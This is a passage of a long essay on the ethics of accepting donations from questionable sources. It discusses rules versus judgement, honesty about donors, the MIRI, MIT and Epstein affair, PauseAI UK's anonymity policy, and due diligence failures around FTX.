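| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Refuses donors under indictment | 15 | 1 | +$5 million |
| Judges each gift and spots one of the three bad ones | 19 | 2 | −$1 million |
| Judges each gift and spots two | 18 | 1 | +$8 million |
| Judges each gift and spots all three | 17 | 0 | +$17 million |

Charities that judge gifts well do best, but one that spots only one bad gift in three would do better to refuse everything, and better still to follow the crude rule about indictments. The case for a rule therefore depends on how far the charity can trust its judgement and on how much a scandal would cost. If each scandal cost only $2 million, accepting everything would bring in $14 million, more than either rule in the table.

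Outsiders can also check a rule more easily than a judgement. Bernholz (2022) notes that the American Civil Liberties Union has long shunned government funding, and that Consumer Reports, which tests products, doesn't take money from product companies. Readers can find out whether Consumer Reports follows its rule, but they could not verify a claim that it had thought carefully about a washing-machine maker's donation and found it harmless. Neither policy implies that the money came from wrongdoing, and a general policy lets a charity turn down a donor without accusing anyone.

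A rule against taking money from questionable sources is hardest to keep when the offer is very large. If an indicted donor offers $55 million, a charity that refuses may be letting 10,000 people die to keep a rule it adopted in order to do more good. Accepting the money, however, would show future donors how large an offer has to be for the charity to make an exception.

### Keeping a rule for the sake of its consequences

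Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can still have good reasons to bind themselves to a rule. One of the three Hubinger gave is that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that they easily convince themselves that whatever brings them money or power is good for everyone. Suppose that fraud for charity would really do more good than harm in one of every 1,000 cases where someone considers it, and that people wrongly think it would in 5% of the others. Then for every person who is right to think so, about 50 will be wrong. Someone who calculates that fraud would do more good than harm should therefore conclude that the calculation is probably wrong.

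This reasoning doesn't carry over well to gifts. If 500 of every 1,000 questionable gifts would do more good than harm, and charities wrongly approve a fifth of the rest, then 500 of the 600 gifts that look worth accepting are worth accepting. The risk of self-deception is a reason to be careful, and to let someone who doesn't need the money make the decision, but it can't justify a complete ban. A utilitarian can refuse ever to commit fraud and still accept some questionable money without contradiction.

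Hubinger's second reason, the "unilateralist's curse", applies to gifts more directly. When several people can each take a step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its value. If a donor approaches 20 charities and 19 refuse, the twentieth should suspect that it has underestimated the danger, especially when a scandal would hurt all of them.

The third reason is that a credible commitment makes cooperation possible. Few customers would deposit money with an exchange that promised never to use it "unless the money would do enough good elsewhere". They need to believe that the exchange would keep its promise even when breaking it looked worthwhile. Similarly, a charity may gain the trust of partners and honest donors if they know that it won't bend its rules for a large donation.

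One objection is that people will keep this kind of integrity only while they calculate that it leads to better outcomes. A commenter, Daryl, found Hubinger's arguments strong but doubted that commitment was "infinitely advantageous", because "A few billion is quite a lot." Lukas Gloor replied that commitment only has to be better on average across the situations a person expects to face, and he thought it clearly was. He added that nobody could be sure enough of getting away with a fraud that might ruin the whole movement's reputation.

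Gloor's reply is a good reason to *make* the commitment, but it less clearly gives someone a reason to *keep* it when the rare exception arrives, with billions at stake and almost no chance of discovery. The consequentialist can say that such a situation never really occurs, but Williams was suspicious of answers like that. He thought utilitarians sometimes rely on far-fetched side effects, such as one lie weakening honesty in the world at large, because they need them to reach the respectable conclusion. The side effects of fraud are not far-fetched, since FTX's customers suffered them, but those of a secret gift from a cigarette company may well be.

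Consequentialists might do better to stop recalculating whether each act is justified. They can judge acts by their results in theory and still train themselves to treat lying as out of the question in practice. Someone who succeeds will have something like the commitments Williams described, and won't drop them when the expected results change. But if they look too closely at why they adopted the rule, they may start to see exceptions again.

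Karnofsky doubted that arguments from usefulness would persuade enough people. This doubt informed his guess that effective altruists had unusually high integrity despite utilitarianism, not because of it. He mentioned a hypothesis that people with high ethical standards are drawn to both utilitarianism and honesty, so the theory isn't what makes them honest. He wrote this before the collapse and offered no data, and he may have overrated his colleagues. His own view was that honesty is usually useful and also "just good", which gives anyone who shares that view a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would be more useful.

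It is hard to tell from outside which kind of integrity a person has. When one founder promised under Hubinger's post never to commit fraud, Gloor pointed out that "anyone who was planning to commit fraud would say the same thing". Another commenter, Devin Kalish, suggested a better test, which was whether effective altruists would refuse Bankman-Fried's money if he later made a few billion dollars some other way. Condemning him required no sacrifice, because FTX was no longer going to fund anybody, but Kalish thought that refusing the new money would be the "real costly signal of commitment".

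At the price of saving a life with bednets, each $1 billion refused could have saved about 180,000 children, if there were enough good places to send the nets. An organisation that refused would prove that it can't be bought. But if the new money were honestly earned and the donor's victims had no claim to it, the organisation would need to explain why proving this was worth so many lives.

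## What honesty requires a recipient to say about donors

A charity can have good reasons to accept a gift and still be dishonest about it. Effective altruism's stated values apply more directly to what a charity says about its donors than to which donors it accepts. But hardly anyone thinks honesty requires a charity to publish everything it knows about every donor, so these values give little guidance until it is clear what counts as dishonest.

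### Lying, misleading and keeping a confidence

Suppose the food bank has accepted $10,000 from a cigarette company that wants no publicity, and a reporter asks the director whether she takes tobacco money. If she says no, she is lying, because she says something she believes to be false to make the reporter believe it.

She could instead say, "Nearly all our money comes from local families and shops." This may be true, but she chose it so that the reporter would conclude there is no tobacco money. Misleading by omission seems little better than lying, since the director deliberately gives the reporter the same false belief.

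She could also keep a confidence by saying that she doesn't discuss individual donors. The reporter learns nothing about the cigarette company, but knows the question is still open and can ask someone else.

If the annual report lists 40 "supporters" and leaves out the largest, it will mislead readers even if the director only wanted to respect the company's wishes. A line saying that one donor gave $10,000 and asked to stay anonymous would correct this without breaking any promise.

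A recipient that wants to keep a donor's identity confidential without lying has to decline to comment on non-donors too. If its director truthfully denies taking money from a casino and an arms manufacturer, then declines to comment on a cigarette company, people will guess that the cigarette company gave. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development, ran into this problem in 2026. It has so few potential donors that someone could identify the real ones by elimination, so it also keeps quiet about who has *not* given. Its director found this annoying, because fundraising advisers first want to know whom the group has already asked.

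### Who has a claim to know

A charity has a duty not to lie to anyone about its donors. Whether it must also volunteer information about them depends on who would receive it and what they need it for.

Michigan Public reports that the law requires little public disclosure and that no universal system records gifts to science. Rob Reich considers this lack of transparency a massive failing, because philanthropy is "a significant form of power in a society" and escapes the scrutiny it deserves. His argument is strong for a think tank that advises governments on AI, because its readers will want to know if an AI company pays for the advice. It is weaker for a bednet charity, because who paid for a bednet doesn't affect how well it works.

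Staff have a better claim to know who the donors are, because they work for the organisation and their reputations are tied to it. When it emerged that the MIT Media Lab had taken money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the researcher Ethan Zuckerman decided to leave. His group worked on social justice, and he wrote that it was "hard to do that work with a straight face" there (quoted by Rayne in *In Epstein's Wake*). Someone at MIT later wrote an article titled *Does this make Epstein my boss?* Staff need to know who funds them to ask that question or to decide whether to resign.

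Other donors need to know anything that would reasonably change their decision to give. If a charity tells small donors that it will close without their help while it holds an anonymous pledge of $1 million, it misleads them. It can keep the donor's name private, but it has to tell them about the pledge.

Victims have the strongest claim when the money is theirs. If the food bank promised the bookkeeper secrecy before learning that he stole the $10,000, it should break that promise, because keeping it would help him hide the money from his employer. Epstein's victims had a different complaint, about his reputation. MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, apologised to them in August 2019 for the university's part in raising it, in a letter titled *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (Reif, 2019).

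### MIRI's contacts with Epstein

Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution and to soliciting prostitution, and spent about 13 months in custody. Federal authorities arrested him for sex trafficking of minors in July 2019, and he died in detention a month later. He had given money to many scientists, and after the arrest people searched his foundations' records for names they knew.

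One of the names was formerly used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit close to effective altruism. In 2009 MIRI had received $50,000 from Epstein for OpenCog, an open-source AI project it sponsored so that the project could take tax-exempt donations. When someone on an online forum asked in 2019 whether this was the same Epstein, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the news had surprised the staff too. They had learned of it days earlier from a newspaper's spreadsheet and at first couldn't find the donation in their own records. Bensinger added that Epstein had approached MIRI in 2016, looking for organisations to support, and that "we decided against pursuing the option".

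On 30 January 2026, the Justice Department released around three million pages about Epstein, according to The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026). The release included an email thread from October 2016, *Re: What MIRI does, and why* (Yudkowsky, 2016). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had sent Epstein a long explanation of its research, its budget, and an update on its annual fundraiser, which had raised $257,000 of its $750,000 target with 12 days left. Epstein asked when the fundraiser had begun. Yudkowsky checked with MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, before answering, and speculated about why donations were slow. Epstein then asked whether Yudkowsky had been "clearing my name with him". Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure what Epstein meant, and that "Nate knows you're Jeffrey E."

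Nathan Young, who often writes on forums popular with effective altruists, read the emails and said the 2019 wording did not feel "super accurate". He wrote, "It wasn't just him approaching and MIRI saying no". MIRI had talked to Epstein after his conviction was public, sent him a lot of information and probably spoken to him on a call.

Yudkowsky recalled in his notes that he tried to explain the problem of making AI safe to Epstein, who didn't seem to follow it. Colleagues told him that Epstein then offered $300,000, and that MIRI looked into whether Epstein was a bad man or the target of a witch-hunt and turned him down. Yudkowsky said he wrote all this off the top of his head, without careful fact-checking or MIRI's approval. The released thread doesn't include the offer or the refusal, so both accounts depend on what colleagues remembered. Yudkowsky also argued that charities shouldn't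 routinely investigate donors.

If they remembered correctly, MIRI refused the money when it was very tempting, since $300,000 would have covered about 60% of the fundraiser's remaining shortfall. But whether MIRI behaved well in 2016 is a separate question from whether it described its behaviour honestly in 2019. A commenter who agreed with Young that the talks were a mistake still defended Bensinger, arguing that "decided against pursuing the option" implies that MIRI took some time to decide.

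The defence seems mostly right. Nothing in Bensinger's sentence is false on the evidence so far. He was asked only about the 2009 gift and volunteered the 2016 contact, which someone trying to hide it probably wouldn't have done. He also may not have known the details. In a note left at the top of his letter, Yudkowsky asks "Rob" and "Nate" for objections and describes the recipient only as "a hedgefundish person".

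Even so, many readers in 2019 probably pictured an unsolicited offer and a quick refusal, and the emails would have surprised them. Bensinger could have prevented this by adding "after a call and some emails", if he knew about them. The omission was small and probably innocent, but it made MIRI look slightly better than a full account would have.

Young suggested that MIRI could have said that it talked to Epstein about funding and then dropped the idea, and that "even the discussion was an error". Saying what happened would be an improvement, but MIRI may not agree that the talks were an error, and others in the debate saw nothing wrong with talking to a felon. Honesty can require an organisation to admit what it did, but not to express regret it doesn't feel.

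OpenCog's founder, Ben Goertzel, gives a fuller account of his own dealings. In *Goertzel vs Epstein* he puts the total he received at about $360,000 over some 17 years, says he was the one who reached out, and lists items as small as $2,000 for a videographer. He had much more to explain than MIRI did, since he had taken money repeatedly. But because he gives the sums, readers can judge how close the relationship was.

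MIRI has also handled a similar problem well. Its *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced its largest grant up to then, $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy "in partnership with Ben Delo". After the partnership fell through, MIRI left the announcement in place and added a note that Delo was no longer involved, that the grant was the same size and that other funders had paid. The note doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy dropped him, but it gives readers enough information to ask.

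### Lessig's argument for anonymous gifts

Epstein gave MIT $850,000 in ten gifts, nine of them after his conviction. The Media Lab, which received much of this, recorded his money as anonymous. Its development director, Peter Cohen, wrote in an email: "Jeffrey money, needs to be anonymous." Philanthropy Daily reports that the calendar of the lab's director, Joi Ito, listed other donors by their full names but Epstein as "J.E."

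Ito resigned in September 2019, after The New Yorker reported the concealment. His friend Lawrence Lessig then published an essay about the affair. As summarised by The Harvard Crimson, Lessig divided donors into four types, from people whose wealth "comes from nothing but doing good" to those who got rich by clear wrongdoing. Epstein belonged to the third type, criminals whose fortunes don't come from their crimes. Lessig argued that an institution that takes money from the third or fourth type should always take it anonymously. The money then still does some good, but the donor can't use it to buy respectability because the public never hears of the gift.

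The journalist Kelsey Piper, who went on to criticise this argument, noted that people in philanthropy had taken it seriously before. The public reaction was much more hostile. The New York Times ran its interview with Lessig under a headline saying that he was doubling down and that anyone who takes Epstein's money should "do it in secret". Lessig sued for defamation and dropped the case after the newspaper changed the headline. In *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* he points out that his essay had called taking Epstein's money a mistake "even if anonymous". The headline was fairly close to his view that an institution should keep such money secret if it takes it at all. But he had some reason to feel misrepresented, because readers who saw only the headline would assume he thought MIT was right to take the money.

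Mano Singham, a blogger, objected in *The ethics of accepting 'anonymous' donations from bad actors* (Singham, 2019) that Epstein's gifts were secret from the public but known to the people he wanted to impress, and that he enjoyed meeting MIT's scientists. Reif disclosed in *Preliminary fact-finding about MIT and Jeffrey Epstein* (Reif, 2019) that in August 2012 he himself had signed a standard letter thanking Epstein. Singham thought it might be different if Epstein had given through a trust with no visible link to him, but expected that a man like that would eventually let people know. Cullen O'Keefe, who relied on anonymity to defend Delo's gifts, similarly wrote that in a truly anonymous system, Ito wouldn't have known who the donor was and Epstein wouldn't have toured the lab.

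A charity's silence also doesn't stop the donor from talking. Epstein took credit for anonymous gifts to MIT of $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates's representatives told investigators that his support had nothing to do with Epstein, and the law firm that MIT hired couldn't determine whether Epstein's claim about Black was true. It wasn't until 2026 that emails seemed to confirm that Epstein had helped arrange Black's gift, according to The Tech's *New emails show Epstein's ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* (2026). So for years, anonymity made his claims harder to check. Some of his other claims may have been invented. One of his charities reported three gifts of $5,000 to the National Council of Jewish Women, but the council said it could find no record of them, according to The Forward's *Jewish Charities Took Epstein's Money For Years*. If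 every charity published a full list of donors, anyone could have caught a false claim like that.

Secrecy can also turn into deception. A gift recorded as "anonymous" at least shows that a name is missing. But Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) reports that in 2013 Ito suggested swapping donations to conceal where Epstein's money came from. Presumably Epstein would have given to another donor's cause, and that donor would have given to the lab. The lab's records would then have shown a respectable name and misled anyone who read them. In 2012, Epstein had sent a professor, Seth Lloyd, two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". ProMarket's *The Epstein Report* quotes the law firm's finding that Lloyd knowingly helped him get round any checks MIT might have made.

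Lessig thought the gifts were a mistake because the secret might come out and cause "real and substantial pain" to people at the lab. This is a good reason, but it doesn't cover people who never find out. Suppose ten researchers work on a secretly funded project, and three would resign if they knew who was paying. If the secret never comes out, nobody feels any pain, but those three still spend years working on terms they would have rejected, because their director decided that they shouldn't have the choice. Most people would think this wrongs them, and Zuckerman's decision to leave suggests that some researchers would resign in this situation.

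Ito's case suggests that concealment can do more damage than the gift. By 22 August 2019 he had published *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, in which he admitted inviting Epstein to the lab and visiting several of his homes. He kept his job for about two more weeks, until people learned how the lab had hidden the money.

A commenter under Singham's post proposed the opposite of Lessig's policy. The charity would take the money openly, condemn the donor in public and have no further contact with them. This would prevent reputation laundering at least as well as secrecy does, and it would deceive nobody. But few donors would agree to it, and one who wanted respectability certainly wouldn't. If a donor did agree, that would be some evidence that they wanted to do good.

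### Two kinds of anonymity at PauseAI UK

People also have respectable reasons to give anonymously. Someone who works for an AI company might support PauseAI UK and fear retaliation from their employer. But critics might suspect that an anonymous donor is an AI company that wants the campaign to attack its competitors. In its 2026 policy, PauseAI UK therefore separated donors whom the charity knows but the public doesn't from donors whom nobody knows. Adding public gifts gives three arrangements:

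| Who knows the donor | Public credit for the donor | Influence over the charity | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Yes | Possible, but in the open | Who gave |
| Only the charity | If the donor talks | Possible and hidden | Only what the charity chooses to say |
| Nobody | If the donor talks and people believe it | Little, unless the donor talks | Almost nothing |

Lessig's argument requires the last arrangement, in which the charity doesn't know who its donors are, because a charity can't do favours for people it can't identify. But PauseAI UK noticed that outsiders can't confirm that a charity really doesn't know its donors. A dishonest charity would also claim not to know them. A charity also has to avoid taking money from people under sanctions, which is difficult if it doesn't know who its donors are.

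PauseAI UK chose the middle arrangement, with safeguards. It collects a name, email address and country from anyone who gives over £1,000, and runs a quick check for sanctions, political office and notoriety. Donors of more than £10,000 must also say where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the donation. Apart from the director, Joseph Miller, no board member has ever earned anything from PauseAI.

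Miller said he would rather publish every donation, but that a large fraction of the available funding comes only if the donors stay publicly anonymous. He also found it a bit embarrassing that a group that wants to make a pause look like common sense has donors who won't support it openly.

PauseAI UK is keeping a confidence by the standards above, because it tells the public that it has anonymous donors, how it checks them and why it would prefer not to have them. The public still has to trust four board members, and staff and volunteers outside the board may not know who pays for their work. The group could easily reduce that problem by publishing the size of each anonymous gift and the general kind of donor, such as "£50,000 from an employee of an AI company". But there are so few potential donors that even this might identify someone.

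### Honesty when asking for money

Charities can also be dishonest with donors themselves. A fundraiser who uses the name ElliotTep raised this on the movement's forum in 2026, when people expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to give away large amounts of stock. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* (ElliotTep, 2026) describes two collective action problems, in which each group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

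Every charity has a reason to approach these employees directly. Suppose 200 charities each ask the same 50 employees for half an hour. Each employee then spends 100 hours listening to pitches, and if they give away the same total as before, the charities as a group have gained nothing. If the charities instead applied to five funds, and only the funds spoke to the employees, each employee would spend two and a half hours. But a single charity that holds back saves each employee only half an hour and may lose its chance of a grant.

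The other problem is dishonesty. ElliotTep, who has worked with major donors, says it is fairly common for people to misrepresent a project, for instance by pitching a plan to reduce chicken suffering as climate policy because the donor cares about the climate. Others ask to meet for advice when they really want money. A charity may get a grant this way, but a donor who finds out will trust everyone less. The donor may also give less the following year, with most of that loss falling on charities that told the truth.

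His advice was to apply to funds instead of pitching to individuals, to be open about wanting money and make it easy to say no, to describe a project's real goals and limits, and to "let the relationship be real". A commenter who raises money for global health found parts of this hard to combine. Someone who announces at the first meeting that they want a grant may spoil a friendship that would have been genuine, and the commenter sometimes couldn't tell whether he was just enjoying a conversation or had an agenda. In that situation, it would be honest to say that a request might come later.

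The main objection was to the author's conflict of interest. ElliotTep works for Senterra Funders, which recommends funds to Anthropic employees, so he was asking charities to stay away from people his own employer was courting. He disclosed this in a footnote, but a commenter named Nick still found the conflict significant and said the post could look like an attempt to protect ElliotTep's "turf". Nick added that thousands of other funds have as much right to approach these employees, so the first problem would recur with funds in place of charities. Another commenter, Abraham Rowe, worried that relying on funds would concentrate power in a few dozen people with similar views.

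ElliotTep agreed that everything he had said "conveniently aligns with my job", but said he believed it. He added that there were far fewer funds than charities and that most of the employees he had talked to preferred to rely on funds. The last point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who talk to a donor adviser are probably more likely than their colleagues to want one. His disclosure made the post honest because it let readers discount his advice, though the advice could still be wrong.

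The conflict of interest affects only part of what he recommended. His employer gains if charities stop pitching, but gets no special advantage if they stop presenting chicken projects as climate policy. In the comments, he narrowed his first recommendation to say that nobody should pitch to Anthropic employees who haven't indicated that they want it. This version is easier to accept because it leaves the decision to the donors.

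Charities owe honesty to disreputable donors too. Before a charity agrees to keep a gift secret, it should tell the donor that it won't lie if somebody asks, that it will tell its own staff if they need to know, and that it will speak up if the money turns out to belong to someone else. A donor who can't accept these terms can withhold the gift, and the charity avoids making a promise it could only keep by deceiving people.

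## How much a recipient must find out about a donor

A charity can only disclose what it knows, so one that never asks where its money comes from will have little to disclose. Suppose the food bank's director has accepted the bookkeeper's $10,000 without knowing that he stole it. Whether she is to blame depends on why she didn't know.

If the bookkeeper has a steady job, no criminal record and a believable story about an inheritance, the recipient's ignorance is innocent, because no check that a food bank could reasonably make would have exposed him. If last week's local paper reported that his employer had suspended him over missing money, and she didn't look him up, she is negligent, because she would have known about the theft if she had taken ordinary care. If a volunteer starts to tell her a rumour about him and she changes the subject so that she can keep using the money, she is wilfully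 blind.

Innocent ignorance excuses the director for accepting the gift, but she must still decide what to do if she finds out. She deserves some blame if she was negligent, and more if the check was easy and the stakes were high. Wilful blindness is nearly as bad as knowledge, and American criminal courts often treat it as knowledge. Lepora and Goodin's conditions for complicity also cover people who are to blame for not knowing.

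If the director checks nothing, she takes a bad risk with every gift, but her carelessness isn't the reason she received stolen money unless a check would have exposed the bookkeeper. So whether effective altruist organisations checked FTX carefully enough is a separate question from what better checks would have found.

### The checks of February 2021

After the BitMEX charges, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it was working with lawyers on a due diligence policy for all donations. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that the Centre had hired an outside firm to research donors who gave more than $20,000 a year. According to a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* that quotes more of the announcement, the Centre had also arranged for TRM, a blockchain analysis company, to trace all cryptocurrency gifts,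 and the changes applied to projects that were legally part of the Centre, such as 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

Donor research mostly means confirming who the donor is and searching for sanctions, court cases and bad press. In early 2022, someone researching Bankman-Fried would have found a famous chief executive with no convictions, backed by some of the world's best-known investors.

Tracing would probably have found nothing either. A blockchain is a public ledger, so a tracing firm can follow coins back through earlier addresses and see whether they came from a hack or a sanctioned account. But the evidence of how much Alameda had taken from customers was in FTX's private records. Coins sent from FTX would have looked like coins from a large exchange, and blockchain tracing doesn't apply to gifts in dollars.

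The Centre was then part of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed around a dozen projects. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, described its reforms in a forum post in October 2024. He wrote that he was unsure how much effort had gone into researching donors before FTX failed. Afterwards, Effective Ventures checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, kept a list of people whose money it would refuse, and gave more weight to judgements of character. The new threshold was higher than the $20,000 announced in 2021, but FTX gave millions, which exceeded both.

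Robinson doubts that even the new process would have uncovered the fraud. The screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misbehaviour, and he thinks finding the fraud would have required at least an expert financial audit. Even an audit might not have been enough. Jonas V, a commenter who had worried about FTX in 2021, said he later relaxed partly because the company had got an audit.

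A much easier check might have been useful. MacAskill now thinks it would have helped a lot to know how badly FTX was run, with no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. TIME reports that the Future Fund gave the Centre $13.9 million, and a charity expecting that much can ask who sits on the donor's board and who runs its finances. The answers wouldn't have proved theft, but they would have been a good reason not to depend on the money. Robinson says that in 2022 some Effective Ventures projects were spending FTX money they had been promised but had not yet received.

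### What the leaders had heard

The outside researchers were looking for public information about strangers, but the Centre had known Bankman-Fried for years. He sat on the board of its American arm until 2019. According to Semafor's source, the Centre's trustees considered allegations in 2018 that he had acted unethically at Alameda, and took no action.

TIME gives the fullest account of the allegations. In April 2018, four Alameda executives met Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document prepared for the meeting, his colleagues accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four left along with about half of the 30 employees. Those who left included Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of the Centre. According to TIME's sources, she and others took their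 concerns to MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In emails that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor".

None of these people warned of a specific crime. They told TIME that they had no "smoking gun" and could not have foreseen a fraud of this size.

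In a 2024 account, MacAskill explained why he discounted what he heard. He had asked the investor closest to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave the Centre's board, and the investor, who also kept some money in Alameda, saw no need. The people who left Alameda had predicted that it would fail, but it and FTX became enormously successful. In 2022 some of Bankman-Fried's former critics advised the Future Fund, took its grants or kept much of their own wealth on FTX. One former employee later wrote that they had "conceded epistemic defeat".

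People who had worked with Bankman-Fried and disliked him still trusted FTX with their savings, which they would hardly have done if they had thought he was stealing from customers. This is a strong defence against the charge that MacAskill should have suspected the theft of deposits.

FTX's success seemed to refute the prediction that Sam Bankman-Fried's business would fail, but it was a weaker reason to trust his character. It couldn't refute the claim that he had lied to colleagues and investors, because a liar can also make a lot of money. The former critics' return is also doubtful evidence of his character. A commenter named huw pointed out that they had moved closer to the money by affiliating with FTX, while people who stayed away were worse off for it.

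The accounts also differ on what the warnings were about. MacAskill remembers complaints that Bankman-Fried was reckless and managed people badly, while TIME's sources say that Mac Aulay questioned his honesty. Both may be right, because the people who left had different grievances. One commenter described the split as an ethical dispute over whether to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. Ben West, a former Alameda manager, replied that he didn't remember this as his main motive, and that he had thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive.

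The evidence for wilful blindness is weaker. MacAskill asked the investor about the board, which someone determined not to know would have avoided doing. But one effective altruist recalled planning a public debate in which he would have challenged Bankman-Fried about his reputation for dishonesty, and said that some of the movement's leaders asked him not to because it might reflect badly on effective altruism. If he remembers correctly, they gave up a chance to learn about the movement's largest new donor in order to protect its image. A person who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. That is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that any charity could test its judgment of a donor by asking whether it would trust a volunteer with the same history.

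Some people had more recent doubts. In November 2021, Jonas V put the chance that customers would lose money at 10% a year, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than fraud. He lowered it to 5% the following March. He told one person about several of his concerns, but that person later remembered little of the conversation. He also approached the Centre's community health team, which handles problems within the movement, but found it short of resources. Despite his doubts, he still lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy. So the failure was partly organisational, because nobody had the job of collecting what different people knew about Bankman-Fried.

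### Whether Sequoia's mistake is an excuse

A common defence is that professionals with far better access were fooled too. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if FTX could deceive Sequoia, which had presumably seen more of its books than any grantee could, then grantees had no reasonable way of knowing about the fraud. Lorenzo, a commenter on MacAskill's first statement after the collapse, *A personal statement on FTX*, thought it "very unfair" to expect recipients or advisers of the fund to outperform the market. Anyone who had seen the fraud coming could have made a fortune by betting against FTX.

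The defence assumes that the professionals looked carefully. Fortune (2022) argued that venture capital firms skipped basic due diligence while putting $2 billion into Bankman-Fried's business. But *How VCs can avoid being tricked by obvious frauds* recounts that Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said it had done extensive due diligence before losing $275 million. More generally, the law professors Aran and Packin write in *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025) that people expect venture capital firms to act as gatekeepers, but the firms are under pressure to invest quickly and often don't do the independent checking that others assume they have done.

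Venture capital firms also have less reason to worry about any one fraud. Temasek's stake in FTX was 0.09% of its portfolio. If a fund splits its money equally among 20 companies and one is a sham, it loses 5%, which a single big success can make up for. A movement that relies on one donor for a third of its income can lose a third of its projects and its reputation at once. Kaufman (2022), in *If professional investors missed this*, argued on similar grounds that effective altruists had far more at stake than the investors and so a greater responsibility to check.

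Another commenter replied to Lorenzo that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders knew more than investors about Bankman-Fried's personality and his circle. This is true, so the comparison with Sequoia is a poor excuse for vouching for him. But knowing someone's personality is an unreliable way to detect fraud. MacAskill notes that three other executives took part in the crime, and that he had heard only that one of them, Nishad Singh, seemed kind, thoughtful and honest.

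The reassuring evidence was also less independent than it looked. Effective altruists took comfort from the investors and from Alameda's former staff. But the former staff had changed their minds because FTX was succeeding, and part of that success was the investors' money. A charity that counted the two as independent evidence would have been far too confident.

### The investigations

Effective Ventures commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures does not plan to publish more details, because doing so could expose what people said in confidence and waive legal privilege. Even if nobody knew, the finding doesn't settle whether anyone was negligent in failing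 to find out.

The Charity Commission, the British regulator, opened its own inquiry in December 2022. According to its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees of Effective Ventures' UK charity acted "diligently and quickly" to protect its funds after FTX collapsed. The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run before the collapse. Two trustees also had roles at the FTX Foundation or its Future Fund, so it was unclear at any given time which organisation they were acting for. Until October 2022 new trustees didn't have to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the charity hadn't followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence of any unmanaged conflict over the FTX money. The report doesn't discuss the warnings of 2018 or whether the charity should have accepted the money, so it doesn't clear the trustees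 on either point.

Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023, wanted an investigation "done externally and shared publicly". She said some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and instead promoted him as a good person. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024), in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, also called for an investigation and listed matters that nobody had explained. The most serious was a report in The New Yorker that, four months before the collapse, many of the movement's leaders received warnings that Bankman-Fried was under investigation for criminal behaviour. According to the post, leaders had said in public only that they personally hadn't seen these warnings.

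Robinson opposed a further inquiry. He doubted that an investigator would find much that courts and journalists had missed. People with private information would probably talk only in confidence, which would stop the investigator from publishing enough to rebuild trust. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees, enough to save about 136 children if spent on bednets.

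His argument works well for the fraud, which Bankman-Fried's trial examined in detail, but less well for what the movement's leaders heard and how they responded. The trial wasn't about that, and most of the evidence is in the leaders' memories and messages. A narrower inquiry could cover when each leader heard each warning and what they did about it. Leaders could also publish much of this themselves at little cost, as MacAskill did for his own part, though readers would have to trust them.

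### Whether charities should screen donors at all

Yudkowsky, whose institute looked into Epstein before turning him down, argues against making such checks routine. He says they take attention that a small organisation needs for its work, and that catching criminals is law enforcement's job. Semafor's reporters mention a similar view, that investigating such allegations is up to journalists, regulators and law enforcement.

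Prosecutors are better placed than charities to investigate donors, because they can demand bank records, while a charity can only search the internet and ask questions. But the police usually act late. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried only after FTX's customers had lost their deposits. A charity also has to decide for itself whether to depend on a donor or praise them in public.

Others want charities to write their policies down. One effective altruist posted the donor guidelines of Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free copyright licences, as a model. Creative Commons adopted them in March 2020, and they apply to anyone who gives more than $10,000 in a calendar year. Fundraising staff search a wealth database and may look at criminal records, sources of income, known associates and the news. They write a report for the chief executive, the lawyers and some board members. Creative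 Commons refuses all money from people involved in making or selling arms, in international crimes, or in making products widely recognised as harmful to health. It also refuses anonymous gifts if it can't find out who gave the money and where it came from. Money from mining, pharmaceuticals, fast food and gambling gets extra scrutiny, and staff review continuing donors every year.

Larks objected that following Creative Commons's rules for a $10,000 gift could use up most of the gift. Under them, an employee of a small vaccine company would count as a high-risk donor, and Larks read the ban on arms as covering anyone who works for the software company Palantir. Larks guessed that Creative Commons doesn't follow the policy strictly. The person who had posted the policy replied that it was only an example, and that a threshold of $50,000 to $100,000 might suit effective altruist organisations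 better.

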